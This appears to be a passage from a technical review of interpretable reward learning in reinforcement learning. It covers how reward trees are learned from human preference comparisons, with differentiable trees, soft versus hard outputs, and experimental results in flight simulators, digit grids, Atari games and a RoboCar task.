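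With ExploRS, people can still read the original goal reward, and nobody has to solve the task first. But the reward the agent learns from changes throughout training, and its learned part isn't designed for people to read. Exploration bonuses also often depend on what the agent has done before, so a person can't work out the reward for a step from the state and action alone. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, describe such rewards as complex, partly for this reason, and study ways to add them without changing which policies are optimal.

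### When equivalent rewards lead to different behaviour

Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies, but agents in training haven't reached an optimal policy yet, and many never will. Jenner and Gleave acknowledge that shaping can make learning easier or harder, so an agent trained on the original reward may behave differently from one trained on the simplified version.

For example, suppose the coffee agent's Q-values all start at 0 and it breaks a decoration early in training. The readable reward gives it 0, so breaking things looks no better than any other action, but the shaped reward gives it 0.9, while a step of wandering has earned at most 0.1. Under the shaped reward, the agent may therefore keep breaking decorations until it learns the long-run value of its other actions. A person who read the reward machine would correctly predict the fully trained agent's behaviour but would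 not expect this phase. In a simulator, the phase only wastes training time, but a physical robot would break real objects. Toro Icarte and colleagues started their Q-values at 2 in the grid worlds, which should largely prevent this, because untried actions then look better than breaking something.

Someone also has to check that the two rewards are equivalent. This is straightforward for a fixed potential, because an engineer only has to verify that the potential depends only on the state and stage, that it is 0 at every ending, and that the program adds the correct difference at each step. A reward that the agent keeps rewriting needs either a proof that covers every update or a new check each time. A program can at least record the return under the readable reward throughout training, as Devidze and colleagues do in their experiments. If the agent's training reward rises while this return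 stays flat or falls, the engineer knows that the two rewards no longer agree. But the comparison can only reveal problems that the readable reward measures. In the coffee task, breaking a decoration and wandering until time runs out both earn 0, so the engineer would need to count the broken decorations separately.

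## How is a reward tree learned from people's comparisons?

When nobody can write down the goal, an algorithm has to learn both the tests and the leaf values of a reward tree from preference labels. Each label applies to a whole recording, but the tree has to give a reward for each step. The yes/no tests are also hard to learn by gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks, which changes every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A slight change in a test's threshold usually leaves every step in the same leaf, so the error stays the same and gradient descent has no direction in which to adjust the threshold.

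Bewley and Lecue therefore divided the problem into four stages. Their algorithm scores each recording, shares the scores out among the leaves, grows the tree and prunes it. Bewley and colleagues kept these stages but changed how most of them work.

### Scoring whole recordings

The first stage ignores the tree and gives every recording a score, so that recordings people prefer score higher. Bewley and Lecue treat each label as a probability. A clear preference counts as 0.9 and a tie as 0.5. Under Thurstone's model, if all pairs are equally noisy, a label of 0.9 means that the two scores should differ by 1.28. (A label of 1 would require an infinite difference.)

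Suppose a person clearly prefers X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z. No set of scores makes all three differences 1.28, because the difference between X and Z is the sum of the other two. The algorithm finds the scores with the smallest total squared error, which are 0.85, 0 and −0.85.

Bewley and Lecue had first tried the Bradley-Terry model. It gave most recordings scores near 0 and a few outliers scores that were several orders of magnitude larger, and a single mistaken label often reordered the whole ranking. Bewley and colleagues later went back to Bradley-Terry and found that the choice of model made little difference. The results probably differ because the algorithms that Bewley and Lecue tried normally estimate the exponential of a score, which exaggerates large differences, whereas Bewley and colleagues fit the scores directly and then rescale them.

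The rescaling sets the standard deviation of the scores to the average length of a recording, and shifts the scores so that either the lowest or the highest is 0. All rewards in the tree then have the same sign, which matters in tasks that can end early because positive rewards encourage an agent to prolong an episode and negative rewards encourage it to finish. Bewley and colleagues used negative rewards for landing an aircraft, where the episode normally ends in success.

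### Sharing a score among the leaves

The second stage turns the scores into leaf values. If recording i has score g_i and lasts T_i steps, each of its steps gets an equal share, g_i/T_i. The value of a leaf is the average share of all the steps in it:

r_leaf = Σ_i n_i · (g_i/T_i) / Σ_i n_i,

where n_i is the number of steps that recording i spends in the leaf.

Suppose there are two recordings of ten steps each and a tree with leaves A and B. The scores are from before the rescaling, which would only multiply every reward by the same factor.

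| Recording | Score | Steps in leaf A | Steps in leaf B | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 8 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Second | 0 | 2 | 8 | 3.2 |

Each step of the first recording is worth 1, and each step of the second is worth 0. Leaf A holds eight steps worth 1 and two worth 0, so its value is 0.8. Leaf B holds two steps worth 1 and eight worth 0, so its value is 0.2. The first recording's predicted return is 8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 6.8, and the second's is 3.2. The tree still ranks the recordings correctly, but the gap between their predicted returns shrinks from 10 to 3.6.

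Leaf B gets a value of 0.2 only because the better recording spent two steps there. The label gives no evidence that those steps helped. Values of 1.33 for A and −0.33 for B would reproduce both scores exactly and would penalise time in B.

Bewley and Lecue tried fitting the leaf values in this way but abandoned it because the results were brittle. Suppose the first recording had spent five steps in each leaf, and the second had spent four in A and six in B. An exact fit would need values of 6 for A and −4 for B, although the recordings differ by a single step. Averaging gives 0.56 for A and 0.45 for B. It underestimates real differences between leaves, but it doesn't produce extreme values from slight evidence.

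Another candidate was TrueSkill, a system Microsoft built to rate video game players from the results of team matches. Bewley and Lecue treated each leaf as a player, each recording as a team and each label as a match result. This gave plausible rewards for a fixed tree. But every possible split changes the number of players, so the program would have had to rerun TrueSkill for each one, which was far too slow.

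All these methods assume that people judge a video by adding up the value of its steps. Bewley and Lecue acknowledge that this assumption has little psychological support. People may remember the end of a video best, or judge what the agent seemed about to do. To reduce the effect of memory, Bewley and Lecue showed the two videos side by side in an endless loop with no time limit.

### Growing the tree

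The algorithm starts with a single leaf and splits one leaf at a time. For each leaf, it considers every feature and every threshold that would separate the recorded steps differently, and picks the best split. Bewley and colleagues' most important change was to the criterion for choosing the best split.

Bewley and Lecue chose the split that most reduced the variance of the per-step scores within the leaves. This is the standard criterion for growing a regression tree, so they could use fast existing software. Bewley and colleagues objected that this criterion is only loosely connected to the real aim of predicting people's preferences, so they chose the split that most reduced the number of labels the tree gets wrong.

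Suppose four ten-step recordings have scores of 9, 6, 3 and 0, and the person preferred each one to the next. A tree with a single leaf predicts the same return for all four. It gets all three labels wrong, because a tie counts as an error.

| Candidate test | Steps that pass it in each recording | Variance removed | Labels still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 10, 10, 0, 0 | 80% | 2 of 3 |
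| Second test | 6, 5, 4, 3 | 5% | 0 of 3 |

The variance criterion picks the first test, which separates the two good recordings from the two bad ones but can't rank the recordings within either pair. Further splits could fix this, but the tree would have more leaves to read. The error-counting criterion picks the second test, which ranks all four recordings correctly with two leaves.

The second test wins by a small margin, because neighbouring recordings differ by only 0.15 in predicted return. An error count does not take this margin into account. Bewley and colleagues also tried a criterion that does, based on the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives each label, but it was much slower and more prone to overfitting.

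Both versions are greedy, so they can miss two splits that help only in combination. Bewley and colleagues stop growing the tree when no single split corrects any more labels, or when it has 100 leaves. They leave less short-sighted criteria to future work.

### Pruning it back

The last stage removes tests and merges leaves until only one leaf is left. It then picks the tree from this sequence with the lowest sum of prediction error and a penalty α for each leaf. Bewley and colleagues set α to 0.005. If the error is the share of labels that the tree gets wrong, an extra leaf must correct more than five labels out of 1,000 to be worth keeping.

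Bewley and Lecue already used the preference labels at this stage, even though they grew the tree using variance. Their program removed the splits in reverse order. Bewley and colleagues instead choose, at each step, the split whose removal does the least harm. This can shrink a tree even when α is 0, because a later split sometimes makes an earlier one unnecessary.

The penalty also determines how much a person has to read. Bewley and Lecue found that the final tree was sometimes quite sensitive to the penalty's value. They used one value in all four of their tasks to avoid picking favourable results.

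The two versions also handle new labels differently. Bewley and Lecue continued from the current tree, but Bewley and colleagues found that this locked the algorithm into poor early choices, because a test that looked good after a few labels could stay at the top of the tree. They therefore grow a new tree from scratch after every batch. In principle, the tree could change completely each time, but in practice the tests tend to settle because each batch becomes a smaller share of all the labels.

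### Choosing which pairs to show

A hundred recordings form 4,950 pairs, but Bewley and Lecue allowed for only about 600 labels, which they estimate take a person an hour. Their algorithm therefore has to choose which pairs to show, and it favours those whose recordings might be very good. It adds two standard deviations to each recording's predicted return, with the standard deviation calculated from the spread of scores in each leaf. The higher the sum of the two results for a pair, the more likely the algorithm is to show that pair.

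Suppose one recording has a predicted return of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has 3 with a standard deviation of 2. Adding two standard deviations gives optimistic estimates of 6 and 7, so the algorithm is more likely to select the second for comparison. If that recording is bad, the label corrects an overestimate that an agent might otherwise exploit. Choosing promising recordings also helps the tree distinguish good behaviour from very good behaviour, so the agent is still rewarded for improving once it is mediocre.

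The algorithm never repeats a pair, and after the first label, each new pair must include a recording from a pair already labelled. Without the second rule, the recordings could split into groups with no labels linking them, and the scores of one group could not be set relative to another's.

It is unclear how much this active choice helps. Bewley and Lecue also ran an online survey in which 62 people each compared ten pairs per task. They updated the tree only once, after all the answers were in, so they chose the pairs at random. They believe active choice would probably have improved the results. Bewley and colleagues compare each new recording with an average of about five randomly chosen earlier ones, and call the results satisfactory.

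### Fixed recordings or a learning agent

Bewley and Lecue tested two sources of recordings. In the offline setting, all recordings exist before the first label. The recordings came from a "pilot" agent as it trained on the true reward, so they ranged from clumsy to skilled behaviour. Bewley and Lecue call this setup somewhat contrived, since anyone who had the true reward wouldn't need to learn one. In the online setting, the agent trains on the current tree, people compare its latest attempts, and the algorithm updates the tree.

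Where the recordings come from matters because a leaf can get credit by association. If the set of recordings is fixed, a leaf that the good ones always pass through keeps its credit, however many labels people add. An agent that trains on the tree can expose the mistake. Suppose it gets stuck in leaf B of the earlier example for a whole episode, and its recording scores 0. Leaf B now holds 20 steps, only two of them worth 1, so its value falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

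This correction stops when the labels run out. Bewley and Lecue fixed the reward after a set number of episodes and let the agent continue training. In two online runs where one of the researchers provided the labels, they fixed the reward after 100 episodes, and the agent's true performance then gradually declined. When they spread the same number of labels over 300 episodes in one task and 190 in the other, performance did not decline. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from one person and one run of each kind.

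Online learning also needs a schedule for labelling. At a constant rate, early recordings get more labels because they are available for longer, yet these recordings show the agent at its least skilled. Bewley and Lecue therefore request more labels as training goes on. With 600 labels in total and 100 episodes, their formula gives 5 labels after the first ten episodes and 115 after the last ten.

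People also have to wait while the agent practises. Bewley and colleagues use an agent that learns to predict how the aircraft will move and plans ten steps ahead using the current tree. It trained for 200 episodes, whereas in one task an agent that didn't learn to predict the aircraft's movement needed about 50,000 to do as well, which took nine hours. A human labeller would have spent most of that time waiting for the next batch.

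The aircraft experiments used an oracle throughout, with no human labellers. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023), a follow-up on the same tasks, also used an oracle and left the preferences of real pilots to future work.

### Trees that gradient descent can train

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, replaced the four stages with a single one. Their tree has soft tests, which send each step partly left and partly right. The share that goes left is

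p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(w · x + b))).

Here x is the input, w holds one weight for each number in the input, b shifts the boundary and k sets how sharp it is. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along the path to it. Because these probabilities change smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can adjust every test at once. The designer fixes the depth in advance, and a tree of depth d has 2^d leaves.

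Kalra and Brown tried two kinds of leaf. For a class leaf, the designer lists the possible rewards, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the leaf learns a probability for each. For an interpolated leaf, the designer gives only a minimum and a maximum, and the leaf learns a point between them. If the range is 0 to 3, a leaf with one third of its weight on the minimum and two thirds on the maximum has a value of 2.

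Kalra and Brown compared class leaves with interpolated leaves in a grid where each cell shows a handwritten digit from 0 to 3, and the digit is the true reward. The most likely reward in every class leaf was either 0 or 3, even after they tried several fixes. The interpolated leaves came close to all four true values and require less from the designer.

To train the tree, the program adds up the tree's rewards over each recording and applies the Bradley-Terry model with its usual penalty for each label. Gradient descent then adjusts the tests and the leaf values together.

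This training divides credit differently from averaging. In the example with leaves A and B, the difference between the two predicted returns is six times the difference between the leaf values. With values of 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty is 0.027. If the values can range from 0 to 1 and the tests stay the same, training pushes them towards 1 and 0, where the penalty is 0.002, so leaf B loses the credit it got just for appearing in a preferred recording. But if the preferred recordings always spend more time in both of two leaves, the labels can't show which of the two matters, and gradient descent may reward either.

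Training can also leave branches unused. In a four-leaf tree for the video game Breakout, two leaves received no steps. Kalra and Brown therefore tried a penalty that grows as a test's average split of steps becomes less even. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.69 for an even split, 1.20 for 90% against 10%, and 2.31 for 99% against 1%. It keeps branches in use, but it also discourages tests for rare events, such as crashes, that a reward may need to detect.

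### Soft and hard output

A trained tree can produce its reward in two ways. The soft output is the average of all leaf values, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. The hard output is the value of the most likely leaf.

Suppose a docking robot has a reward tree with one test, "closer than one metre", and leaf values of 1 for yes and 0 for no. A sharpness of 5 per metre gives the following outputs.

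| Distance to the dock | Soft output | Hard output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1.5 m | 0.08 | 0 |
| 1.2 m | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0.8 m | 0.73 | 1 |
| 0.5 m | 0.92 | 1 |

The soft output rises as the robot approaches, so it guides the robot from further away. But every leaf contributes to every reward, so an engineer can no longer trace a reward to one short chain of tests. The hard output is a rule that people can state in one sentence, but it gives the robot no guidance until it crosses the one-metre line. Kalra and Brown describe the same tension between rewards that work well for training and rewards that people can read, and they suspect that hard output sometimes makes the reward too sparse.

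Hard output is less accurate than soft output even before any agent trains on it, because the training fits the soft output to the labels. In the grid with digits from 0 to 3, a tree with four interpolated leaves predicted 96.5% of new labels correctly with soft output and 94.1% with hard output. With digits from 0 to 9 and a tree of depth 4, which has 16 leaves, accuracy was 90.8% with soft output and 81.8% with hard output. Each uncertain test is another point where the two outputs can differ.

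Hard output can also surprise a reader who follows the more likely answer at each test from the top of the tree. Suppose the first test sends a step left with probability 0.6. The next test on the left splits it evenly, so each leaf there has a probability of 0.3. The test on the right sends almost everything to one leaf, which has a probability of nearly 0.4. Hard output comes from that leaf, but the reader would have gone left at the first test.

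### Tests that read as sentences, and tests on images

Each test in Bewley and colleagues' trees compares one named feature with a threshold, such as "altitude below 50", so a path through the tree can be read as a sentence made of these conditions. Growing the tree also selects features, because a feature that no test uses has no effect on the tree's output.

The sentences are readable because people prepared the features. With help from aerospace engineers, Bewley and colleagues reduced the 78 numbers that describe each step to 30 features, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Kalra and Brown criticise this dependence on hand-made features, which is impractical for images. "Pixel 312 is brighter than 0.4" also tests one feature, but a reader can't tell what it means for the reward.

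One-feature tests are also poorly suited to conditions that combine features. Suppose the docking robot should slow down as it gets closer. A single soft test can combine speed and distance, but a tree of one-feature tests needs many leaves to approximate the sloping boundary in steps. The combined test is still easy to read if it has only two or three named inputs. Kalra and Brown, for example, gave their tree only the position of a cart and the angle of the pole balanced on it, so they could plot each test as a coloured map over position and angle.

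When the input is a whole image, each test has hundreds or thousands of weights. Each image in the digit grids has 784 pixels. Kalra and Brown started from a blank image, switched each pixel on and off, and recorded how much the probability of going left changed. The heatmap for one test showed a bright vertical stroke and the dark outline of a 2, so a reader could see that the test separates ones from twos.

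This worked for a tree with four leaves. In the tree with 16 leaves, Kalra and Brown saw some patterns but found it hard to say exactly how the tree sorted the digits. Bewley and colleagues reported no such difficulty with their aircraft trees of about 20 leaves, so leaf count is a poor measure of readability unless the tests are of the same kind.

Heatmaps had given mixed results on video games in earlier work. For Breakout and Beam Rider, Kalra and Brown instead sorted recorded screens by their probability of going left and showed the first and last. The reader has to guess which difference between the screens matters. In Breakout, a screen with many missing bricks probably also shows a higher score and a later stage of the game. Someone would have to edit the screens and rerun the test to find out which of these affects the result.

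### Newer work on trees and rules

Several recent papers try to make soft tests easier to read in trees that choose actions, but not in reward trees. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) keeps only the feature with the largest weight in each test after training. The resulting tests are easy to read, but if a test depends almost equally on speed and distance, dropping one of them discards nearly half of the rule. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) describes "freezing" a tree by making its soft tests extremely sharp, which turns them into yes/no tests that can still combine many features. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) adds a term to the training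 objective so that each test relies on fewer features from the start. Reward trees could use the same techniques, though a change that barely affects which action a policy picks might, in a reward tree, still change the rewards an agent learns from.

Other researchers write readable rewards as code or lists of rules. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write and improve reward programs until they fit an expert's demonstrations. To train language models, *AutoRule* (2025) extracts yes/no rules and rewards an answer for the share of rules it satisfies. It also adds the score of an ordinary reward model, so a person can read only part of the final reward. Li (2025) trains decision trees on five human ratings of each answer to predict which of two answers a language model prefers.

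Asking people to give reasons for their comparisons could reduce credit by association. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people tag each preference with a reason, such as safety or smoothness, and the reward model learns to predict both the preference and the tag. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) also uses comparisons with stated reasons. Neither uses a tree, but a tree-growing algorithm could use a reason such as "it kept a safe distance" to choose which features to consider first. In the example with leaves A and B, if a person had explained that the first recording was better because of what happened in A, that would have justified leaving B at 0.

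## How much performance is lost by training on a reward tree?

An agent trained on a learned reward tree can do worse than one trained on the true reward because the labels contain too little information or because the tree is too simple to express what they contain. In the first case, a neural network trained on the same labels would also fall short, so only a comparison with such a network can show how much of the loss comes from the tree. All the experiments here used simulated tasks or games with a known true reward or score, which researchers needed to measure the loss.

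### Trees compared with the true reward

Bewley and Lecue tested reward trees on four tasks. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pole upright and holds it there. In LunarLander, it lands a spacecraft gently on a pad. In FoodLava, it escapes a lava zone and goes around two walls to reach food, and in RoboCar it drives around four obstacles to a goal. An agent trained on each task's hand-written reward served as the baseline. The algorithm learned each tree from 600 labels, or 620 when survey respondents provided them.

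| Task | Oracle, fixed recordings | 62 survey respondents, fixed recordings | Oracle, learner's own recordings | One person, learner's own recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Matched the standard | Slightly below the oracle result | Slightly better than with fixed recordings | Not tested |
| LunarLander | Slightly below | Slightly below the oracle result | Slightly worse than with fixed recordings | Almost matched, on the second attempt |
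| FoodLava | Slightly below | Failed | Slightly better than with fixed recordings | Almost matched, on the second attempt |
| RoboCar | Matched the standard | Failed | Slightly worse than with fixed recordings | Not tested |

With an oracle, a few hundred labels were enough to come close to the standard in every task. Bewley and Lecue trained five agents per task, but with fixed recordings all five used the same tree. Differences between those runs therefore reflect variation in agent training, not how much the result would change with different labels.

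The survey labels worked in only two of the four tasks. In FoodLava, the tree gave a high reward to the entire upper third of the maze, so the agents solved most of the maze and then had no reason to continue to the food. The respondents' ranking of the tasks by how hard it was to give feedback predicted where the method would succeed. Human judgement may not explain the whole difference from the oracle, because the survey showed random pairs and the oracle runs used active selection.

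The tree format can't explain the failure in FoodLava. The true reward there is 1 in the food region, −1 in the lava and 0 everywhere else, and a tree with three tests and four leaves can represent it exactly. A network trained on the same recordings might have made the same mistake, but Bewley and Lecue did not train one.

Performance held up when one of the researchers spread the same number of labels over more of the training, and differences between the trees explain why. In the first LunarLander run, the tree rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. In the second, with the labels spread out, the tree rewarded a slow descent and penalised a fast one, and the agent landed softly. The first FoodLava tree gave its highest reward to an area larger than the food region, and the second did not.

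Both second runs almost matched the standard, but the labeller had already practised on the first runs. The second LunarLander run also lasted only ten episodes after the reward was final, compared with 100 in the first, so a decline had little time to appear.

### A scale for the loss

To compare results across tasks, Bewley and colleagues defined the oracle regret ratio:

oracle regret ratio = (G_true − G_learned) / (G_true − G_random).

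All three terms are median returns under the true reward. G_true is the return of agents that use the true reward, G_learned that of agents that use the learned reward, and G_random that of a random policy. Suppose these returns are −200, −240 and −1,000. G_learned is then 40 below G_true, and G_random is 800 below it, so the ratio is 40/800, or 0.05. A ratio of 0 means that the learned reward works as well as the true one, and 1 means that the agent does no better than a random policy. The ratio is negative if the learned reward produces better behaviour than the true one.

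The ratio has two limitations. It depends on how badly the random policy performs, so the same shortfall of 40 would give a ratio of 0.2 if the random policy lost only 200. It also compares medians, so rare disasters hardly affect it.

### Trees and networks in a flight simulator

Bewley and colleagues compared trees with neural networks on three simulated flight tasks. In Follow, the agent turns its jet to fly in formation with another aircraft. In Chase, it pursues an aircraft that manoeuvres at random, without dropping below a safe altitude. In Land, it approaches a runway. They trained each reward model on 1,000 oracle labels for 200 recordings and repeated every experiment ten times. The table gives the median oracle regret ratio, with the best of the ten runs in brackets.

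| Reward model | Follow | Chase | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.000 (−0.010) | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.014 (−0.030) |
| Tree, splits chosen by labelling errors | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.050 (0.011) |
| Tree, splits chosen by variance | 0.284 (0.158) | 0.126 (0.065) | 0.062 (0.010) |

The networks did about as well as the true reward in all three tasks. The better trees, which had about 20 leaves, lost between 4% and 12% of the difference between the true reward and random flying.

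How the tree was grown affected performance as much as the choice between a tree and a network. Choosing splits by labelling errors instead of variance cut the median performance loss by more than half in Follow and by about two thirds in Chase. Some of the loss that seemed to come from using a tree was therefore due to a poor method of growing it. The remaining loss may shrink too, since the algorithm still picks one split at a time and Bewley and colleagues did not tune the penalty on tree size for each task.

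The negative ratios mean that, surprisingly, the agent performed the task better with a learned reward than with the reward that defines the task. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be better shaped. This is plausible because the agent plans only ten steps ahead in episodes of 20 or 25 steps, so it could benefit from a reward that favours good positions early.

In Follow and Land, the better trees predicted the direction of more labels correctly than the networks did, yet the agents trained on those trees performed worse. Part of the reason may be that a tree's reward is constant within each leaf. The true reward in Follow falls by 1 for every unit of distance from the other aircraft. If a tree tests distance only at 50 and 100, it gives the same reward at a distance of 5 as at 45. Such a tree can still rank most recordings correctly, but an agent trained on it has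 no incentive to get closer than 50.

Bewley and colleagues also plotted 500 flights for the best run of each model. In Follow, the flights of the tree-trained agent were almost indistinguishable from those of the network-trained one. In Chase, the agent trained on the better tree dropped below the safe altitude in eight of the 500 flights (1.6%). So few drops barely affect a median, but they would matter a great deal in a real aircraft.

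Final performance doesn't show how fast an agent learns. When Bewley and colleagues repeated the Follow task with the slower agent that does not predict the aircraft's movements, the variance-based tree seemed to give the best results of the three reward models after 200 episodes and the worst after 50,000. They did not have time to check whether this also happens in the other tasks.

Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) report the same regret ratios in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, so this follow-up is not an independent replication. It too relied on oracles, although its full title ends with "from Human Feedback". They also report that they chose the tree's settings by informal search and took the network's design from earlier work, which would favour the trees if it favoured either.

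### Fewer labels and more mistakes

An oracle that never makes mistakes is a poor substitute for a person, so Bewley and colleagues also tested trees and networks with less data and worse labels, using five runs for each setting. Cutting either the labels or the recordings to a quarter caused no major drop in performance. Adding more than 1,000 labels or 200 recordings brought little improvement. In another test, the oracle gave less weight to the early part of each recording, as a forgetful person might, and both kinds of model still performed well.

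They also made the oracle choose the worse recording some of the time. Performance did not fall significantly in any task until about 20% of the labels were wrong. Networks still did better than trees in most of these tests, but their lead tended to shrink as conditions got harder. The trees' results varied more smoothly from one setting to the next.

These simulated mistakes are probably less harmful than many human ones. The oracle made them according to the Bradley-Terry model, so most were on pairs of similar quality, where a wrong label matters little. People can make the same mistake repeatedly, such as always preferring a dramatic turn to a safe one, and more labels would then reinforce the mistake instead of averaging it out.

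Correct labels don't guarantee a good tree either, because a leaf can get credit just for appearing in good recordings. Bewley and Lecue suspect this happened with the survey labels in FoodLava, where most recordings that reached the upper third of the maze went on to reach the food.

### Do trees lose less when the true reward is complicated?

The median ratios of the better trees and the networks differed by 0.120 in Follow, 0.070 in Chase and 0.036 in Land. The true rewards become more complicated in the same order. The reward in Follow is a weighted sum of three features. The reward in Chase has a preferred distance of 20 and a penalty of 100 for flying below an altitude of 50. The reward in Land has 15 terms, four of which are yes/no conditions. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees lose less when the true reward is complicated, but add that testing this would take further experiments.

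Trees should do well on some complicated rewards because they can represent thresholds easily. A penalty that starts at a fixed altitude takes a single test, while a steady slope takes many leaves. This advantage is limited to thresholds, and Land also has 11 terms without them, which a tree with 20 leaves can only approximate roughly.

The evidence is also thin, because it comes from only three tasks, which differ in much more than their rewards. From Chase to Land, the tree's ratio rose slightly, from 0.040 to 0.050, and the gap narrowed only because the network's ratio rose more. Regret ratios from different tasks are hard to compare, since random flying may do far worse in one than in another. The correlations between learned and true rewards, which do not depend on random flying, show a similar trend. A cleaner test would keep one flight task and vary only the oracle's reward, from a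 simple slope to a long list of conditions.

### The cost of tracing a reward to one leaf

Kalra and Brown's differentiable trees make it possible to measure the trade-off more directly, because the soft and hard outputs come from the same trained tree and so share the same labels, tests and leaf values. The difference in performance between agents trained on the two outputs therefore shows how much performance is lost by making every reward traceable to a single leaf.

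In the grids of handwritten digits, Kalra and Brown measured each policy's expected return as a percentage of the best possible return, averaged over 100 grids. The trees in the table have interpolated leaves.

| Digits in the grid | Leaves | Soft output | Hard output | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 2 | 99.98% | 100% | 98.2% |
| 0 to 3 | 4 | 98.06% | 95.27% | 99.5% |
| 0 to 9 | 16 | 97.3% | 92.9% | 97.7% |

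With soft output, the tree came within 1.5 percentage points of the network in both harder grids and outperformed it in the simplest one. Switching to hard output lowered performance by 2.8 points with four digits and 4.4 points with ten. In these two grids, most of the gap between the network and the traceable reward therefore comes from the hard output rather than the tree structure.

The design of the leaves mattered much more. With class leaves, the agents reached only 71.7% of the best return with four digits and 79.6% with ten, whichever output they used. A random policy reached about 8%.

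Hard output can hurt performance by giving the agent less guidance or less accurate rewards. In these grids, inaccuracy seems the more likely cause. Every cell shows a digit and has its own reward, so the agent gets feedback without having to reach a distant goal. The hard output is also less accurate before any agent trains on it, since training fits only the soft output to the labels. If inaccuracy is the cause, some of the measured performance loss comes from fitting the soft output but using the hard one, and making the tests gradually sharper during training might reduce it. With only the digits 0 and 1, two leaves are enough to represent the true reward, and hard output didn't reduce performance.

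### Larger losses in video games

Kalra and Brown also trained agents on two Atari games, Breakout and Beam Rider, where the reward model's only input is stacks of video frames. They compared their trees, both with and without the penalty for uneven splits, to T-REX, an earlier method that learns the reward with a neural network. They did ten training runs for each reward, each lasting 10 million steps.

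The table gives interquartile means, which are averages of the middle half of the scores. The ordinary mean and standard deviation follow in brackets.

| Reward used in training | Breakout | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft, no penalty | 12.8 (20.2 ± 34.4) | 94.9 (237.2 ± 322.2) |
| Tree, hard, no penalty | 16.6 (50.0 ± 105.3) | 64.1 (189.4 ± 284.6) |
| Tree, soft, with penalty | 29.3 (83.5 ± 130.9) | 30.2 (39.9 ± 40.7) |
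| Tree, hard, with penalty | 15.0 (51.5 ± 100.6) | 7.6 (107.6 ± 288.2) |
| T-REX network | 48.9 (58.3 ± 42.4) | 254.9 (323.1 ± 335.9) |

By interquartile mean, the best tree with soft output reached 60% of the network's score in Breakout and 37% in Beam Rider. With hard output, the best figures were 34% and 25%.

Even these figures overstate how well the trees would do in practice, because they use the best setting for each game. The penalty more than doubled the soft tree's score in Breakout but cut it by about two thirds in Beam Rider. An engineer with only preference labels, and not the true score, would not know which setting to choose. The network is also a weak baseline in Beam Rider. Kalra and Brown found that agents trained on either kind of reward often moved to one side of the screen and never fired.

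These losses are consistent with the idea that trees do better with complicated rewards. The true reward in Breakout is simple, since the player scores by hitting bricks. But it is hard for a tree to recognise those hits in raw images with only a few tests, whereas the flight trees could use 30 features that people had prepared.

Scores vary so much between runs that the choice of average can reverse a result. In Breakout, the soft tree with the penalty has a higher mean score than the network (83.5 to 58.3) but a lower interquartile mean (29.3 to 48.9). A few very high scores can produce this pattern. If nine runs score 10 and one scores 400, the mean is 49 and the interquartile mean is 10.

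The comparison between soft and hard output is equally fragile. By interquartile mean, soft output scores higher in three of the four pairs. The exception is Breakout without the penalty, where hard output scores 16.6 and soft output 12.8. By ordinary mean, hard output also scores higher in Beam Rider with the penalty, so each output leads in two pairs. The games therefore provide some evidence that traceable rewards hurt performance, but not a reliable estimate of how much.

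Kalra and Brown suspect that hard output makes the reward too sparse in the games. A hard reward needn't be sparse, since every leaf can have a non-zero value, but it can stay the same for long stretches. An agent then learns little from it, for the same reason that it learns slowly from a single reward at the goal. The exception in Breakout does not fit this explanation well. Without the penalty, only two of that tree's leaves were in use, so its hard output could take only two values, but it still scored higher than the soft output. Scores varied so much between runs that this could easily be chance.

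Potential-based shaping, which Kalra and Brown did not try, could test the explanation. An engineer could keep the hard output as the reward that people read and use the soft output as a potential to give the agent extra guidance, without changing which policies are optimal under the hard reward. If agents then scored much better, a lack of guidance would be at least part of the problem, and people could keep the traceable reward. If scores didn't improve much, the cause might be errors in the hard reward, which shaping cannot correct, or a potential that gave poor guidance.

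## What can a person find out by reading the reward?

An engineer who accepts some loss of performance gets a set of rules to inspect in return. Researchers who read learned reward trees have found faults in them, including some that the agent's behaviour did not reveal, but these researchers already knew the correct reward. A few experiments have measured how well other people understand a reward, with more mixed results.

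### A car that earned reward for facing away from its goal

In RoboCar, a car has to drive around four obstacles to a goal. Bewley and Lecue learned a reward tree for this task from the answers of 62 survey respondents. Agents trained on it sometimes reached the goal and sometimes did not try to. The tree shows why. It tests the car's distance to the goal, its vertical position on the map and its bearing (the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the goal).

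| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.16 from the goal | Highest |
| Between 1.16 and 5.84 from the goal | Positive but smaller |
| Further away, vertical position outside −1.64 to 1.68 | Negative |
| Further away, inside that corridor, heading more than about 124° away from the goal | Positive |
| Further away, inside that corridor, heading at a smaller angle to the goal | Negative |

The rules about distance are sensible. But a car far from the goal loses reward for leaving a narrow corridor around its starting position, and inside the corridor it earns reward for facing away from the goal.

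Both faults are examples of causal confusion, which means rewarding something that merely accompanied good behaviour in the training data. The corridor rule arose because the car starts every episode facing right, while the goal appears in a random place. The agent that produced the recordings therefore reached goals on the right more easily, and in most of the successful recordings the car drove straight ahead and rarely left the corridor.

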